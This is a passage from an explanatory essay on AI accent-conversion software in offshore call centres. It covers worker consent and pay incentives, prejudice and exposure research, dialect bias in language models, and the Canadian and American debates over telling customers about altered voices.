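It also matters when the employer imposes the condition. Suppose a company that used to reject applicants because of their accents now offers one of them a job if he uses the software. He has gained an option, though the old rule may have been unfair. If the company tells a worker who has been there five years to turn on the software or leave, it threatens to take away a job he already has. His signature on the same consent form would be much weaker evidence of free agreement than the applicant's.

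### When each worker's choice hurts the others

Even workers who can turn accent conversion on and off themselves may not get the result they want. Suppose 100 workers take similar calls and start with the same satisfaction score. Their employer pays each worker 100 rupees a month for every point his score is above the team average and deducts 100 for every point below it. Accent conversion raises a worker's score by 10 points.

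Sixty of the workers would each give up 600 rupees a month to avoid using the software. The other forty like it, mostly because customers insult them less, and would each pay 300 rupees a month to have it. The table shows what happens to one of the sixty.

| Who uses the software | Change in his pay | Cost of using it | Total, in rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only he does | +990 | −600 | +390 |
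| Everybody except him | −990 | 0 | −990 |
| Everybody | 0 | −600 | −600 |

He gains 990 rupees in the second row instead of 1,000 because his own higher score raises the team average by a tenth of a point. Switching the software on takes him from 0 to 390 rupees if nobody else uses it, and from −990 to −600 if everybody else does. He is 390 rupees better off using it, however many others do.

All sixty therefore switch it on, and so do the forty who like it. Everybody's score rises by 10 points, so nobody is above average and nobody earns the extra pay. The sixty are each 600 rupees worse off than if the software had never arrived. In a secret ballot beforehand, the workers would have rejected it by 60 votes to 40. Yet the vendor could truthfully announce that 100% of workers choose to keep it on. Sanas's 97% figure may reflect enthusiasm, but usage alone isn't enough to rule out this kind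 of pressure.

With different payoffs, all 100 workers would vote for the software. Suppose the employer pays 100 rupees for each point above a fixed target, which all the workers just met before the software arrived. When everyone uses it, each worker earns an extra 1,000 rupees. The sixty come out 400 rupees ahead after subtracting 600 for their dislike of it, and the forty come out 1,300 ahead. But once the employer raises the target by 10 points, the extra pay disappears and the sixty are again 600 rupees worse off.

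Less abuse could also make everyone better off, even if the employer still compares workers with one another. If the software spared each worker the sixty insults he would pay 800 rupees a month to avoid, he would gain 200 rupees a month overall. An employer could check whether this is realistic by counting abusive calls with accent conversion on and off.

Individual choice can also work even if not everyone benefits, provided the employer compares workers who use the software only with other users, and the rest only with one another. Using the software would then no longer raise anyone's pay, so the sixty would leave it off and lose nothing. The forty would use it and each gain the equivalent of 300 rupees. To give the sixty a real choice, the employer would have to accept lower scores from them. Zhou Koval's proposal needs a pay rule like this one as well as a switch.

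### Wishes formed under bad conditions

Even if a worker voted for the software in a secret ballot, some critics would hesitate to take his wish at face value. They suspect an adaptive preference, meaning one formed by adjusting to a narrow or unfair set of options. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the best-known account of the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), whose title refers to the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour.

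Call-centre workers have many chances to form such preferences. A worker who has heard since school that good English sounds foreign, and was then told in training that his own vowels are a fault, may come to agree, much as French-speaking students in Montreal had absorbed a low opinion of French speakers. *Identities on call*, a 2013 article, found that some Indian workers adopted parts of their work identities outside the call centre. This could be adaptation, or it could be young people trying something new and liking it.

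It may be impossible to know what workers would want if the industry had never influenced them. Jan Padios interviewed dozens of Filipino workers and went through call-centre training, and concludes in Zócalo Public Square's *Are Call Centers Rebranding the Philippines?* that call centres had both affected Filipino identity and helped to construct it.

The suspicion of adaptation is easier to justify for some wishes than others. Kumar wanted customers to stop being angry with him. Almost anyone would want that, however many options they had, and he can use the software for this without thinking an American accent is better than his own. There is more reason to suspect adaptation when a worker says he is ashamed of his accent and would hide it even from polite customers.

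Workers can reasonably find it insulting when outsiders discount what they say. These critics seldom have to take the calls, yet they claim to know a worker's mind better than he does. Rajan-Rankin warns against seeing workers in poorer countries only as victims of globalisation, and Damien Foxx clearly enjoyed inventing his new name. The critics' suspicion could also apply to workers who agree with them. If one worker's upbringing makes his wish to hide his accent unreliable, upbringing could equally explain another worker's attachment to his.

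The philosopher Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that people who have adapted to bad conditions can still make judgements about their own lives, and that outsiders should work with them to improve those conditions. For accent conversion, this suggests that a worker's stated wish should decide whether the software changes his voice. His employer should not treat that wish as approval of the abuse or the pay rules that helped to produce it. One way to learn how much his wish depends on the abuse and the pay rules is to ask what he would choose if he could hang up on abusive callers without losing pay.

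### Bargaining as a group

The sixty workers in the example can't solve their problem individually, but a union could negotiate for all of them. It could hold the secret ballot, insist on separate pay comparisons and stop the employer from raising targets once scores improve. It could also bargain for the workers' right to end abusive calls.

The unions most visibly involved so far don't represent the workers whose accents are being changed. In Canada, unions representing about 32,000 workers at Bell, Rogers and Telus asked a parliamentary committee for federal limits on how companies introduce AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter. Global News reported that labour leaders and academics worried that accent conversion could mislead customers and affect Canadian jobs. These are legitimate concerns for Canadian workers, but a worker in Manila may want the software because it helps him compete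 for those jobs, so he needs his own representatives.

Bargaining at one company has limited power because outsourcing companies compete with each other, just as their workers do. If one company lets workers opt out without penalty and its scores drop, the client firm may move the contract. CX Today's *12 of the Top 20 Customer Service BPOs Are Modifying Their Agents’ Accents* shows how common the practice is among the largest firms. Everise had Krisp's software at 10,000 workstations by June 2025 and planned to extend it to 28,000 workers, according to March (2025), in *Everise Neutralizes Foreign Contact Center Agent Accents with AI*.

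The work could also go to another country. Sandeep Marwah, a vice-president at the outsourcing company HGS, told McCann that HGS recommends South Africa because its workers' accents make conversion less necessary. Indian workers who successfully refused the software might lose their jobs to people whose accents customers already accept. Industry-wide agreements, or rules that client firms impose on all their suppliers, would reduce this risk.

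### Who controls the recordings

A worker may agree to let software change their voice during a call without agreeing to let a company keep recordings of it. Zhang says that Sanas's program runs on the worker's laptop and that audio never passes through Sanas's servers. Periatt adds that Sanas does not record or store the audio. Even if both statements are true of every installation, the employer may keep its own recordings, because call centres commonly record calls.

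Developers would find such an archive valuable because it contains natural speech in the accents they want to convert, including the names and amounts of money that customers most need to hear correctly. They could also use it to train an AI system to handle the calls by itself. A worker who is happy to use accent conversion may object to training a system that could replace him, so the employer should ask for his consent to each separately.

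Legal protection for workers varies by jurisdiction. European data regulators say employees can seldom consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because the employer has so much more power. India's 2023 Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets employers process personal data for employment purposes without consent. A union could secure further protections, such as separate permission for AI training, payment for recordings, and a ban on making a synthetic copy of a worker's voice after they leave.

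### When the alternative is automation

A worker can refuse his employer's terms more easily when another employer would hire him. AI may leave him with fewer employers to turn to. Fortune (2025) reported job losses in the Philippines, although the industry still depended on human workers. The Washington Post reported that chatbots in India were already handling password resets and balance updates by mid-2025. M. V. Prasanth, Teleperformance's chief operating officer in India, says AI is moving repetitive tasks to self-service systems and not replacing jobs, according to Oneindia. That would still leave fewer simple calls for new recruits.

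Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam, told The Washington Post that his corporate clients all ask him to help them employ fewer people. Sarvam had helped one insurer make 40 million automated calls.

Accent conversion might slow this process by making human workers more attractive to client firms. If so, some workers could sensibly accept it to keep their jobs, and banning it for their sake could leave them worse off. But their agreement would not show that they would choose the software if their jobs were safe.

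The same vendors may also sell the alternative, AI that handles the calls itself. In Fisher's sponsored post of September 2025, Zhang contrasted Sanas with companies that try to remove people from customer service. In October 2026, Sanas (2026) introduced Supervised AI, in which AI systems conduct the calls and a person oversees them. Foroudian (2026) explains in *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* that one supervisor can monitor up to four calls at once, privately guide the AI, or take over a conversation and hand it back later. At that limit, 25 supervisors could cover 100 simultaneous calls that once needed 100 workers.

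The remaining workers would speak mainly to customers the AI had trouble helping. Many of these customers would already be annoyed, and Wang and colleagues found that American customers rated workers lower for an Indian accent when a call ended badly. A supervisor might therefore face more pressure to convert his accent than when he also handled the easy calls.

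## Whether hiding accents strengthens prestige norms

A worker with an Indian accent may have good reasons to turn on accent conversion, such as fewer insults or better pay. His choice also affects others with that accent, because customers hear it less often. Critics argue that if enough workers do this, the software will preserve the prejudice it protects them from.

They reason that when software removes accents from calls, customers become less familiar with those accents and have less reason to revise a low opinion of the people who use them. Customers then keep preferring converted voices, so employers convert more calls and the accents become even rarer. The whole effect is weak if any of these steps is weak.

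### The idea of a neutral accent

The prestige norm predates accent-changing software. The American linguist Rosina Lippi-Green calls it standard language ideology, "a bias toward an abstracted, idealized, non-varying spoken language", and argues that schools, the media and the courts promote it. People with this bias believe that English has one correct pronunciation and that other accents deviate from it.

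*Standard Language Myth* (2019) criticizes a 1993 dictionary entry that defines Standard English as "substantially uniform" and well established in the speech and writing of the educated. The definition treats speech as if it were as uniform as writing. Spelling can be nearly uniform because schools and editors enforce it, but educated people in Boston, Atlanta and Edinburgh pronounce the same sentence differently. The definition also risks being circular, since people may count as educated partly because of how they speak.

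Linguists reject the idea of a neutral accent for a similar reason. A speaker from Ohio has particular vowels and rhythms, just as a speaker from Hyderabad does. Ohio speech passes without comment in Ohio but sounds American in Glasgow, so whether it seems neutral depends on what the listener is used to. Sanas sells both American and British target accents, which would make little sense if either were English without an accent.

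A company can still have a good reason to choose American pronunciation for American customers, because they know it best. The choice becomes ideological when the company calls it "neutral" and treats the worker's own speech as a fault. Officials can do the same. For example, a US proposal on call centres refers to "American Standard English". Payne, Austin and Clemons (2024) go further in *Beyond the Front Yard*, describing accent-modification services as agents of "racial commodification and linguistic dominance".

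Photo filters encourage people to compare their faces with a standard, and accent software may do the same for voices. But the software could also undermine the prestige norm, because a worker who switches an American accent on and off shows that the accent is no measure of his ability. Software that gives Americans an Indian accent would show the same thing, though vendors have few customers for it.

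### Accents that companies leave alone

In May 2026 the Canadian linguists Babel and Cardoso criticised the telecommunications company Telus for using accent conversion on its offshore workers. Telus said some customers had difficulty with "heavy foreign accents". In *Accentism for profit?* the linguists call this explanation a leap in logic, because the strength of an accent is a poor guide to how well people understand it. They add that workers in India or the Philippines may speak English as a first language.

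They also ask why Telus, if its aim is comprehension, does not appear to convert the accents of workers from Quebec, Newfoundland or Cape Breton. Telus could answer that Canadians know these accents better, or that customers complain about them less. Familiarity would be a fair reason, but complaints would be a weaker one because prejudice also affects who complains. A company concerned with comprehension would offer the software to any worker customers often misunderstand, including a Newfoundlander, and to nobody else.

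Babel and Cardoso compare accent conversion to glasses that change the skin tone of everyone the wearer sees. The comparison works well for a customer who understands every word but dislikes the accent, but less well for one who mishears the amount on her bill, because an accent, unlike skin colour, can make speech harder to understand.

They suggest that a listener who struggles with an accent should ask whether it is a "them problem" or a "me problem". If other people understand the speaker, the problem is probably the listener's, and more experience would help. That is sound long-term advice, but a customer whose phone has stopped working needs to understand the worker today.

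### How much customers would otherwise hear

Suppose the customer in Ohio makes ten six-minute support calls a year and always reaches an Indian worker. Accent conversion then means she hears one hour less of Indian English a year. If she also meets a colleague from Hyderabad for half an hour each week, those meetings give her about 25 hours a year, so losing the hour of calls hardly matters. But a customer in a town with few Indian residents may talk to Indians almost only on support calls. The loss therefore falls mainly on the listeners with the least experience of Indian English.

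Employers were also changing workers' accents long before the software arrived, so a fair comparison is with the trained accents and Western names that customers had been hearing since about 2000, not with how workers speak at home. Employers also used to reject some applicants for their accents. When the software helps such a person get hired, it does not hide an accent that customers would otherwise have heard.

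This reply has limits, because training rarely removed an accent completely. Customers still got some practice understanding the accent, and many could tell that the worker was abroad. With better software, they could lose both the practice and the clue to where the worker is.

When accents are hidden, customers' loss of comprehension is easier to estimate than their loss of tolerance. Listeners adapt to a new accent within minutes, so not hearing it on a few calls does little lasting harm to their understanding. For *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* (2023), Rovetti, Sumantry and Russo played sentences in white noise to 112 people at a Toronto university. A native speaker read 31 of the sentences and a Mandarin speaker read the other 31. Once listeners were used to the task, the Mandarin-accented speech initially took more effort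 to follow than the native speech, but the difference was gone after ten sentences.

### Whether contact reduces prejudice

Listeners who come to understand an accent more easily may not think better of the speaker. Rovetti and colleagues also asked their listeners to rate the speakers. Ratings of competence rose slightly as people heard more sentences, but by a similar amount for the foreign-accented speaker and the other speaker. Ratings of warmth did not change significantly, nor did willingness to spend half a day with the speaker. The study used only one speaker for each accent, and listeners rated the two about equally overall, so there was little prejudice to reduce.

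Getting used to an accent might still make listeners more likely to believe its speakers. In the Polish-accent experiment in *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers* (Grabka and Lev-Ari, 2021), British listeners trusted the Polish speakers 22 points less than the British ones on a 100-point scale, but only 14 points less if they had heard Polish-accented stories first.

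Barlow and colleagues, whose replication failed, also pointed out a flaw in the original comprehension test. The listeners who had practiced with the Polish accent had already heard the exact recordings used in the test, while the others had heard the same sentences from British speakers. The first group may have remembered the recordings without learning the accent.

Research on prejudice between groups offers far more data, though little of it concerns accents. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed what is now called the contact hypothesis, that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice if the two groups have equal status, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of the authorities. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies and found that contact typically reduced prejudice, usually toward the whole group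 as well as the people met.

Newer evidence points to a much smaller effect. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) collected 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants. Preregistration makes it harder to hide failures or pick out favourable results. In experiments that isolated contact from other activities, the average benefit was 0.08 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.43 in Pettigrew and Tropp's analysis. An effect of 0.08 is like raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Lowe's model predicts that about a quarter of future contact programmes will make relations worse.

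Contact also improved relations between the people who met more than it improved their views of the group. Lowe describes an experiment in which Salma Mousa assigned Iraqi Christians to football teams with or without Muslim players. Six months later, those from mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims, but Mousa detected no effect on whether they would visit a restaurant in Mosul or donate to a mixed charity. A customer who warms to one worker in Hyderabad will probably never speak to him again, so any benefit to other Indians depends on the customer extending that warmth to them, and this kind of effect was the weakest in these experiments.

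In *Mitigating U.S. Undergraduates' Attitudes Toward International Teaching Assistants*, Kang, Rubin and Lindemann (2015) had undergraduates solve problems with foreign teaching assistants. The students afterwards rated the assistants as better teachers and easier to understand. A support call also involves solving a problem together, but the worker is there to serve the customer, and a manager may be timing the conversation.

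Sharma, Levon and Ye asked 821 people to rate 38 accents by name for *50 years of British accent bias*, and found that the ranking of accents in Britain had barely changed since a 1970 survey. The label "Birmingham" still rates poorly, according to Accent Bias in Britain's *Results*, although Britons have had half a century of chances to hear the accent on television, while travelling and at work. French-speaking students in Montreal heard their own accent every day and still rated its speakers as less intelligent. Familiarity is not enough to remove a low opinion of an accent, though these surveys don't show whether opinions would have been worse without it.

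A good call can improve a customer's opinion of Indians only if she knows that the worker is Indian. Accent conversion can hide this, so she may credit an American instead. If the company converted the worker's accent but told her where he was, she would lose practice with the accent but still know she was talking to someone in India. Researchers could test whether such calls still improve customers' opinions of Indians.

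### Calls that make attitudes worse

People usually call customer service because they have a problem. A customer who spends twenty minutes failing to get a refund from a worker she can hardly hear may think less of everyone with his accent.

Poor sound can contribute to this. Dragojevic and Giles (2015), in *I don't like you because you're hard to understand*, played people a story in a standard American or a Punjabi accent, sometimes with background noise. Rovetti and colleagues report that in the stricter of the two experiments, louder noise put listeners in a worse mood and lowered their ratings of the speaker's competence, but not of his warmth. Listeners were blaming the speaker for the noise, and noise cancellation might prevent some of this in a call centre without hiding anyone's accent.

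Laurence, Schmid and Hewstone (2017), in *Ethnic Diversity, Inter-group Attitudes and Countervailing Pathways*, surveyed white British people in England and found that those with more exposure to other ethnic groups, at work or in their neighbourhoods, had more good encounters and more bad ones, which have opposite effects on attitudes.

Some psychologists have argued that one bad encounter does more harm than one good encounter does good. According to Bond, Dixon and colleagues (2023), in *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*, later studies had mixed results, but nearly all found that good encounters are more common. In their own surveys in Britain and Northern Ireland, bad encounters were generally more strongly linked to prejudice when they happened online than face to face. A telephone call falls somewhere between online and face-to-face contact. Such surveys cannot rule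 out that prejudiced people are quicker to describe an encounter as bad.

Some friction may even be useful. In a factory experiment in West Bengal that Lowe describes, Arkadev Ghosh placed Hindus in all-Hindu or mixed Hindu and Muslim teams. Mixing lowered productivity on tasks that required constant coordination, but those were also the tasks where it tended to improve Hindus' attitudes toward Muslims. If phone calls worked the same way, the effort of understanding each other might improve attitudes too. But customers have only a few minutes to get past a bad start, rather than the weeks that factory colleagues have.

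Accent conversion can itself make a call go badly. Babel and Cardoso report that call-centre workers have seen customers become abusive when an accent seemed fake because the words did not match it. An American accent combined with Indian turns of phrase could provoke the same reaction.

### A model of exposure and prejudice

A small calculation shows how these possibilities play out over time. Suppose half of a company's customers mark workers down for an Indian accent. If the company converts no calls, that share stays at 50%, because hearing capable Indian workers offsets whatever else feeds the prejudice. If it converted every call, the share would rise by *k* percentage points a year. Converting half the calls has half the effect. Each year, the company converts the same percentage of calls as the percentage of customers who object to the accent. This gives:

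next year's share = this year's share + *k* × fraction of calls converted this year.

Lowe's average suggests trying *k* = 4, since contact raised tolerant answers from 50% to about 54%. The typical experiment involved one hour of contact, as much as ten six-minute calls. With this value, the share of customers who object would rise from 50% to 50 + 4 × 0.50 = 52% after one year and 52 + 4 × 0.52 = 54.1% after two.

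| Effect of hearing the accent on calls | *k* | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces prejudice as much as contact in Lowe's experiments | 4 | 52.0% | 60.8% | 74.0% |
| Reduces it a tenth as much, because customers hear the accent elsewhere | 0.4 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Makes no difference | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Increases prejudice, because too many calls are frustrating | −4 | 48.0% | 40.8% | 33.2% |

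Whether accent conversion entrenches or reduces prejudice depends on the sign of *k*. If *k* is positive, hearing accented workers improves attitudes on balance, so conversion entrenches prejudice; if *k* is negative, conversion reduces it, the opposite of what critics argue. The sign depends on how calls go. If a good call helps as much as a bad one hurts, *k* is positive when more than half of calls go well. If a bad call does four times as much harm as a good one does good, *k* is positive only when more than 80% go well.

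Growing demand, the step that turns the chain into a loop, raises the share only slightly. With *k* = 4, the share reaches 74% after ten years when demand responds to prejudice, and 70% when conversion is fixed at half of all calls. If an employer converted every call from the start, the share would reach 90%. Client firms often decide whether to convert calls for reasons such as cost or competition, so conversion could spread even if customers became more tolerant.

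The figure of 4 is probably too high. It depends on every further hour on the phone doing as much good as the first, and on brief service calls working as well as planned encounters. The persistence of the British ranking also suggests that ordinary exposure is a weak remedy. A value close to zero, positive or negative, seems more likely. In that case, lost exposure would entrench prestige norms slowly, if at all.

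A company could estimate *k* by randomly dividing customers into two groups and converting accents on only one group's calls for a year. It would then measure what both groups think of Indian speakers they have never met, because satisfaction scores for the calls could not show the effect.

### Speakers who adjust to their listeners

Defenders of accent conversion can also point out that people have always changed how they speak to suit a listener. Howard Giles, who ran the British accent survey of 1970, developed communication accommodation theory to explain this. Speakers often converge, or move towards the other person's way of talking, to gain approval or to be understood. In the early 1980s the linguist Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency and found that she shifted her pronunciation towards each client's without being told to.

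Speakers also diverge when they want to mark a difference. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Bourhis and Giles, an interviewer with a prestige English accent told people learning Welsh that the language had a dismal future. Many answered in a stronger Welsh accent, and some used Welsh words.

Accommodation theory makes it hard to argue that a worker betrays himself or his community by sounding more American on the phone. But the software leaves out much of what makes accommodation a social act. The Cardiff assistant could shift her accent a little or a lot, and her clients could shift theirs towards hers. A worker whose employer has locked the software on cannot make his accent less like that of a customer who insults his country. The customer never has to adjust, and the software gives the worker the same target accent whoever is on the line.

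### The same norms in other AI systems

People now hear processed or artificial voices outside call centres too. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) played 250 people ready-made voices labelled with the listeners' own accents. The voices came from two popular services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. The table shows how often listeners agreed with the label.

| Accent on the label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
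|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

When listeners disagreed with a label, they mostly heard an American or British voice. Their ratings of sound quality did not differ significantly by accent, so a developer who checked only quality would have missed the problem. Copies of real people's voices did better, and listeners judged them about equally good at reproducing each accent. The study used 2024 versions of both services, and newer voices may be more accurate.

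Michel and colleagues also interviewed 26 people about copies of their own voices. Several said Speechify had neutralised their accents, and some found the polished result attractive for presentations. One Indian participant said the only Indian voice available on an assistant sounded like mockery, so they used the default. If a company offers a poor version of an accent, low demand for it does not show that customers prefer an American one.

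Speech recognition also puts pressure on speakers, who can't embarrass software into making an effort as they might a human listener. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which major systems made nearly twice as many errors with African American speech as with standard American speech. It also describes users who change their rhythm or choice of words so that a machine will understand them. One participant in Michel and colleagues' study could get a voice assistant to set a timer only after switching from an Indian accent to an American one.

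Language models can react to dialect in written text. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues adapted the matched-guise test to text. They gave models, including GPT-4, passages in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like. The models associated the African American English passages with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English. Training on human feedback made the models more positive when someone mentioned Black people openly, but it did not remove the negative associations with the dialect.

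In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Minh Duc Bui and colleagues reported a similar problem in newer models. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made biased decisions about them. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it dialect text. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, naming a speaker's race produced much less bias than the dialect itself, so a safeguard against racial bias may not prevent bias against the way people speak.

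This matters for call centres that use language models to grade transcripts. Accent conversion changes a worker's pronunciation but not his words, so a phrase such as "do the needful", which is ordinary in Indian English, still appears in the transcript. An employer could check for bias by having the model grade the same call twice, once with the worker's own phrasing and once with an American equivalent.

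## What customers are told about altered voices

A customer who hears a well-converted accent cannot know that software has changed it unless the company tells her. In 2026, a dispute in Canada turned what companies should tell customers into a political issue.

### The Telus dispute

Telus is one of Canada's three big telephone companies. Its subsidiary Telus Digital runs call centres for Telus and other companies. In a June 2025 post on its website, Telus Digital described a partnership with Tomato.ai, which makes accent-conversion software. It promised to reduce "accent-related friction" and address "mispronunciations" while preserving the speaker's identity, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Using AI to mask accents of call centre agents 'misleading,' says union*. The Logic's *Accent-smoothing AI tools conceal customer service outsourcing, unions allege* reports that Telus Digital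 also advertises the technology as a service.

On 30 April 2026 Roch Leblanc of the union Unifor spoke for an alliance of three unions before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. He said that at least one of the big three, which he didn't name, was using AI to mask the accents of workers abroad, "altering how customers perceive who they are talking to" (*Evidence, Number 036*, 2026). He asked for a ban on using AI to deceive Canadians, and for customers to have the right to know when a company is using AI and to speak to a human based in Canada.

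His evidence was that workers abroad had demonstrated the software to union members on calls between colleagues. Michael Phillips of the United Steelworkers described one such call to The Globe and Mail. MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers* reports that the overseas worker laughed while switching the software on and off, making a Filipino accent come and go. The story shows that the worker had the software, but not that Telus's Canadian customers were hearing it.

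News outlets disagreed on whether Telus was changing how workers sounded to Canadian customers, even when summarising the same Globe and Mail article. iPhone in Canada's *Telus Uses AI to Change Agent Accents. Rogers and Bell Won't* stated that it was, while MobileSyrup called this unclear. Rogers and Bell told the newspaper that they did not use such software and had no plans to. Telus did not respond when Global News asked.

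Telus later told Canadian HR Reporter that it does not currently use the tool on calls with its subscribers in Canada, which conflicts with iPhone in Canada's account. The demonstrations are consistent with both accounts, because Telus Digital's workers may use the software on calls for other companies. The statement does not cover those companies' customers, and "currently" leaves open whether Telus's own subscribers heard converted voices in the past.

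Richard Gilhooley, the Telus Digital spokesman, also promised "clearer disclosure messaging" about AI in call centres, including tools that improve "voice clarity and transmission quality". He gave no date or wording. A notice that used those terms could cover accent conversion without mentioning accents.

The unions were concerned partly about jobs. Leblanc told the committee that automation and offshoring had eliminated more than 20,000 telecoms jobs in 10 to 15 years. Lévesque (2026), reporting for The Canadian Press, wrote that the unions feared customers would believe they were speaking to employees in Canada. But a company can send work abroad without using accent conversion. Corey Mandryk of the United Steelworkers told the same committee that the operations centre for Rogers's mobile network was now in Noida, India.

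### Whether conversion deceives the customer

Deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, which can be done without lying. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a man who packs his luggage so that people will think he is going on a journey. A worker with a converted accent may likewise say nothing untrue during a call, but the customer may still be wrong about how the worker sounds, where he is, or whether he is human.

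A customer who hears a worker's altered voice will probably assume that the American accent is his own. Whether this mistake matters depends on what she would do if she knew. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has used a similar test since 1983. It considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect her choices. A customer who asks for a charge to be removed, and gets it removed, may have lost nothing by the mistake.

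Sales calls are different because a customer's false belief about the seller can affect how they spend their money. Krisp, for example, credits accent conversion with higher cruise sales. Some customers may have bought because they could now understand the offer, but others may have bought because they thought the seller was a fellow American.

Customers are more likely to care where the worker is. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, gives two reasons for wanting to know: protecting personal data and supporting American jobs. It cites a 2015 settlement with AT&T over call-centre staff in three countries who had sold the customer information needed to unlock stolen phones. The FCC does not say how often staff in the United States do the same. An honest answer also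 helps a customer who asks because she doesn't want to deal with an Indian.

Companies know that most customers who hear an American accent will assume the speaker is in America, although an accent doesn't prove location and plenty of people in Ohio have Indian accents. If an employer converts accents for clarity and lets workers say where they are, the customer's mistake about location is a side effect. But an employer that also gives workers Western names and tells them to avoid saying where they are is deceiving customers, as some employers did long before the software existed.

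Employers can't indefinitely excuse customers' mistaken conclusions as a side effect of altering workers' voices. Once a company knows about the mistake, and knows that one sentence would correct it, it is choosing to leave customers misinformed. That choice is harder to defend if the company profits from the mistake. Vonage chose to leave its converted voices slightly robotic, which may reduce the problem, but only if customers notice and understand why.

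A customer on a call with accent conversion is talking to a person, who hears her, chooses the words and can change his mind. She may doubt this if his voice sounds synthetic. On a call run by Sanas's Supervised AI, she could mistake the software for a person. If she is told only that the call "uses AI", she would not know which kind of call she is on, and might become convinced that a human worker is a machine.

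### Comparisons with noise cancellation and call recording

Shawn Zhang of Sanas compares accent conversion to noise cancellation, which he argues people use for clarity, not to hide that they are somewhere noisy. Both tools change the sound and leave the words alone. Noise cancellation can also hide a clue to where the worker is, since background voices suggest a call centre.

Zhang's comparison between removing office noise and changing an accent holds only for the gain in clarity. A customer who learns that software has removed the noise still hears the worker clearly and has no reason to rate him differently. If she learns that software has changed his accent, any gain in clarity remains, but a gain that depended on her not knowing he was Indian may disappear.

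Christy Zhou Koval thinks companies deceive customers if they hide that a worker's voice has been altered. Companies already tell customers that they are recording a call, and she asks why they could not also say, "This conversation has been subject to voice processing".

Her proposal would be cheap and familiar, but an accent notice differs from a recording notice. A recording notice concerns the customer's own words and lets her decide what to say with that in mind, whereas an accent notice reveals that the worker has an accent his employer wanted to change. Zhou Koval's wording avoids exposing him because "voice processing" could equally mean noise cancellation, but for the same reason the customer learns very little from it.

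A better approach might be to announce accent software the way companies often announce recording, on every call. A phone network could say before all its calls, including those answered in Ohio, that some of its staff use software to change their accents. This would inform customers without singling out any worker. A customer who wanted to know about her own call could ask, and the employer should let the worker answer truthfully.

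### How customers may react once they know

Telling customers that a voice is altered respects their wish to know, but it may bring back the prejudice the software was blocking. A customer who would have rated a converted voice fairly may mark the worker down once she learns he is in India.

Telling customers that a worker's accent has been altered could leave him worse off than if he had used his own accent. The notice would give prejudiced customers a respectable excuse for a low rating, just as a refused refund would. Many customers will sincerely object to a company disguising voices, but others can raise the same objection because they dislike talking to an Indian. The worker gets the blame even if he had no say in using the software.

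There appears to be no published experiment in which a company told real customers that software had changed a human worker's accent. The closest evidence comes from an experiment Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019, in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either human workers or an AI voice system. The system sold as well as proficient workers when it did not identify itself, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it announced at the start that it was a machine. Customers then became curt and thought the system less knowledgeable and empathetic.

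Customers would probably react less to learning that a worker's accent has been changed than to learning that they are talking to a machine. But Luo's experiment shows that disclosure can change how customers respond even when the service stays the same. The experiment is also a reason to avoid vague notices about "AI", which could lead customers to mistake a human worker for a machine and treat the worker with less goodwill.

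Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the conversation reduced the damage. Late disclosure would also give a call-centre worker time to show that he can solve the problem. But a customer who doesn't want to read her card number to someone abroad needs to know where he is before she gives it. She could learn about the accent software at the end of the call or from a general notice. Until an employer knows how a notice affects ratings, it should exclude ratings from calls with a notice when it sets workers' pay.

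Another option is to let customers turn on accent conversion themselves, on their own phones, so that they would know about the change without an announcement. This would help customers who have trouble understanding the worker, but it would not protect him from insults, because customers who left the software off would still hear his accent.

### The FCC's proposal

Two American proposals and one European law would require companies to tell customers certain things, but none clearly requires them to disclose accent conversion.

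| Rule | Where the worker is | Whether an AI system is speaking | Whether software changed a human's accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal | Yes | No | No |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes | Unclear |

The FCC adopted its proposal for public comment on 26 March 2026. It would apply to telephone, cable and satellite television companies, and to their internet services, but not to banks or airlines. At the start of every call handled abroad, the company would have to tell the customer that the worker is outside the United States and that the customer can ask for someone inside it. Transferred customers could not wait longer than if they had reached an American call centre directly. The FCC also proposes limiting the share of calls handled abroad, possibly to 30%, and requiring calls involving passwords or card numbers to be handled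 in the United States.

The sample notice names the worker's country and immediately asks whether the customer wants a transfer. Like the landlords in Baugh's study, the customer can turn the worker away before he has done anything.

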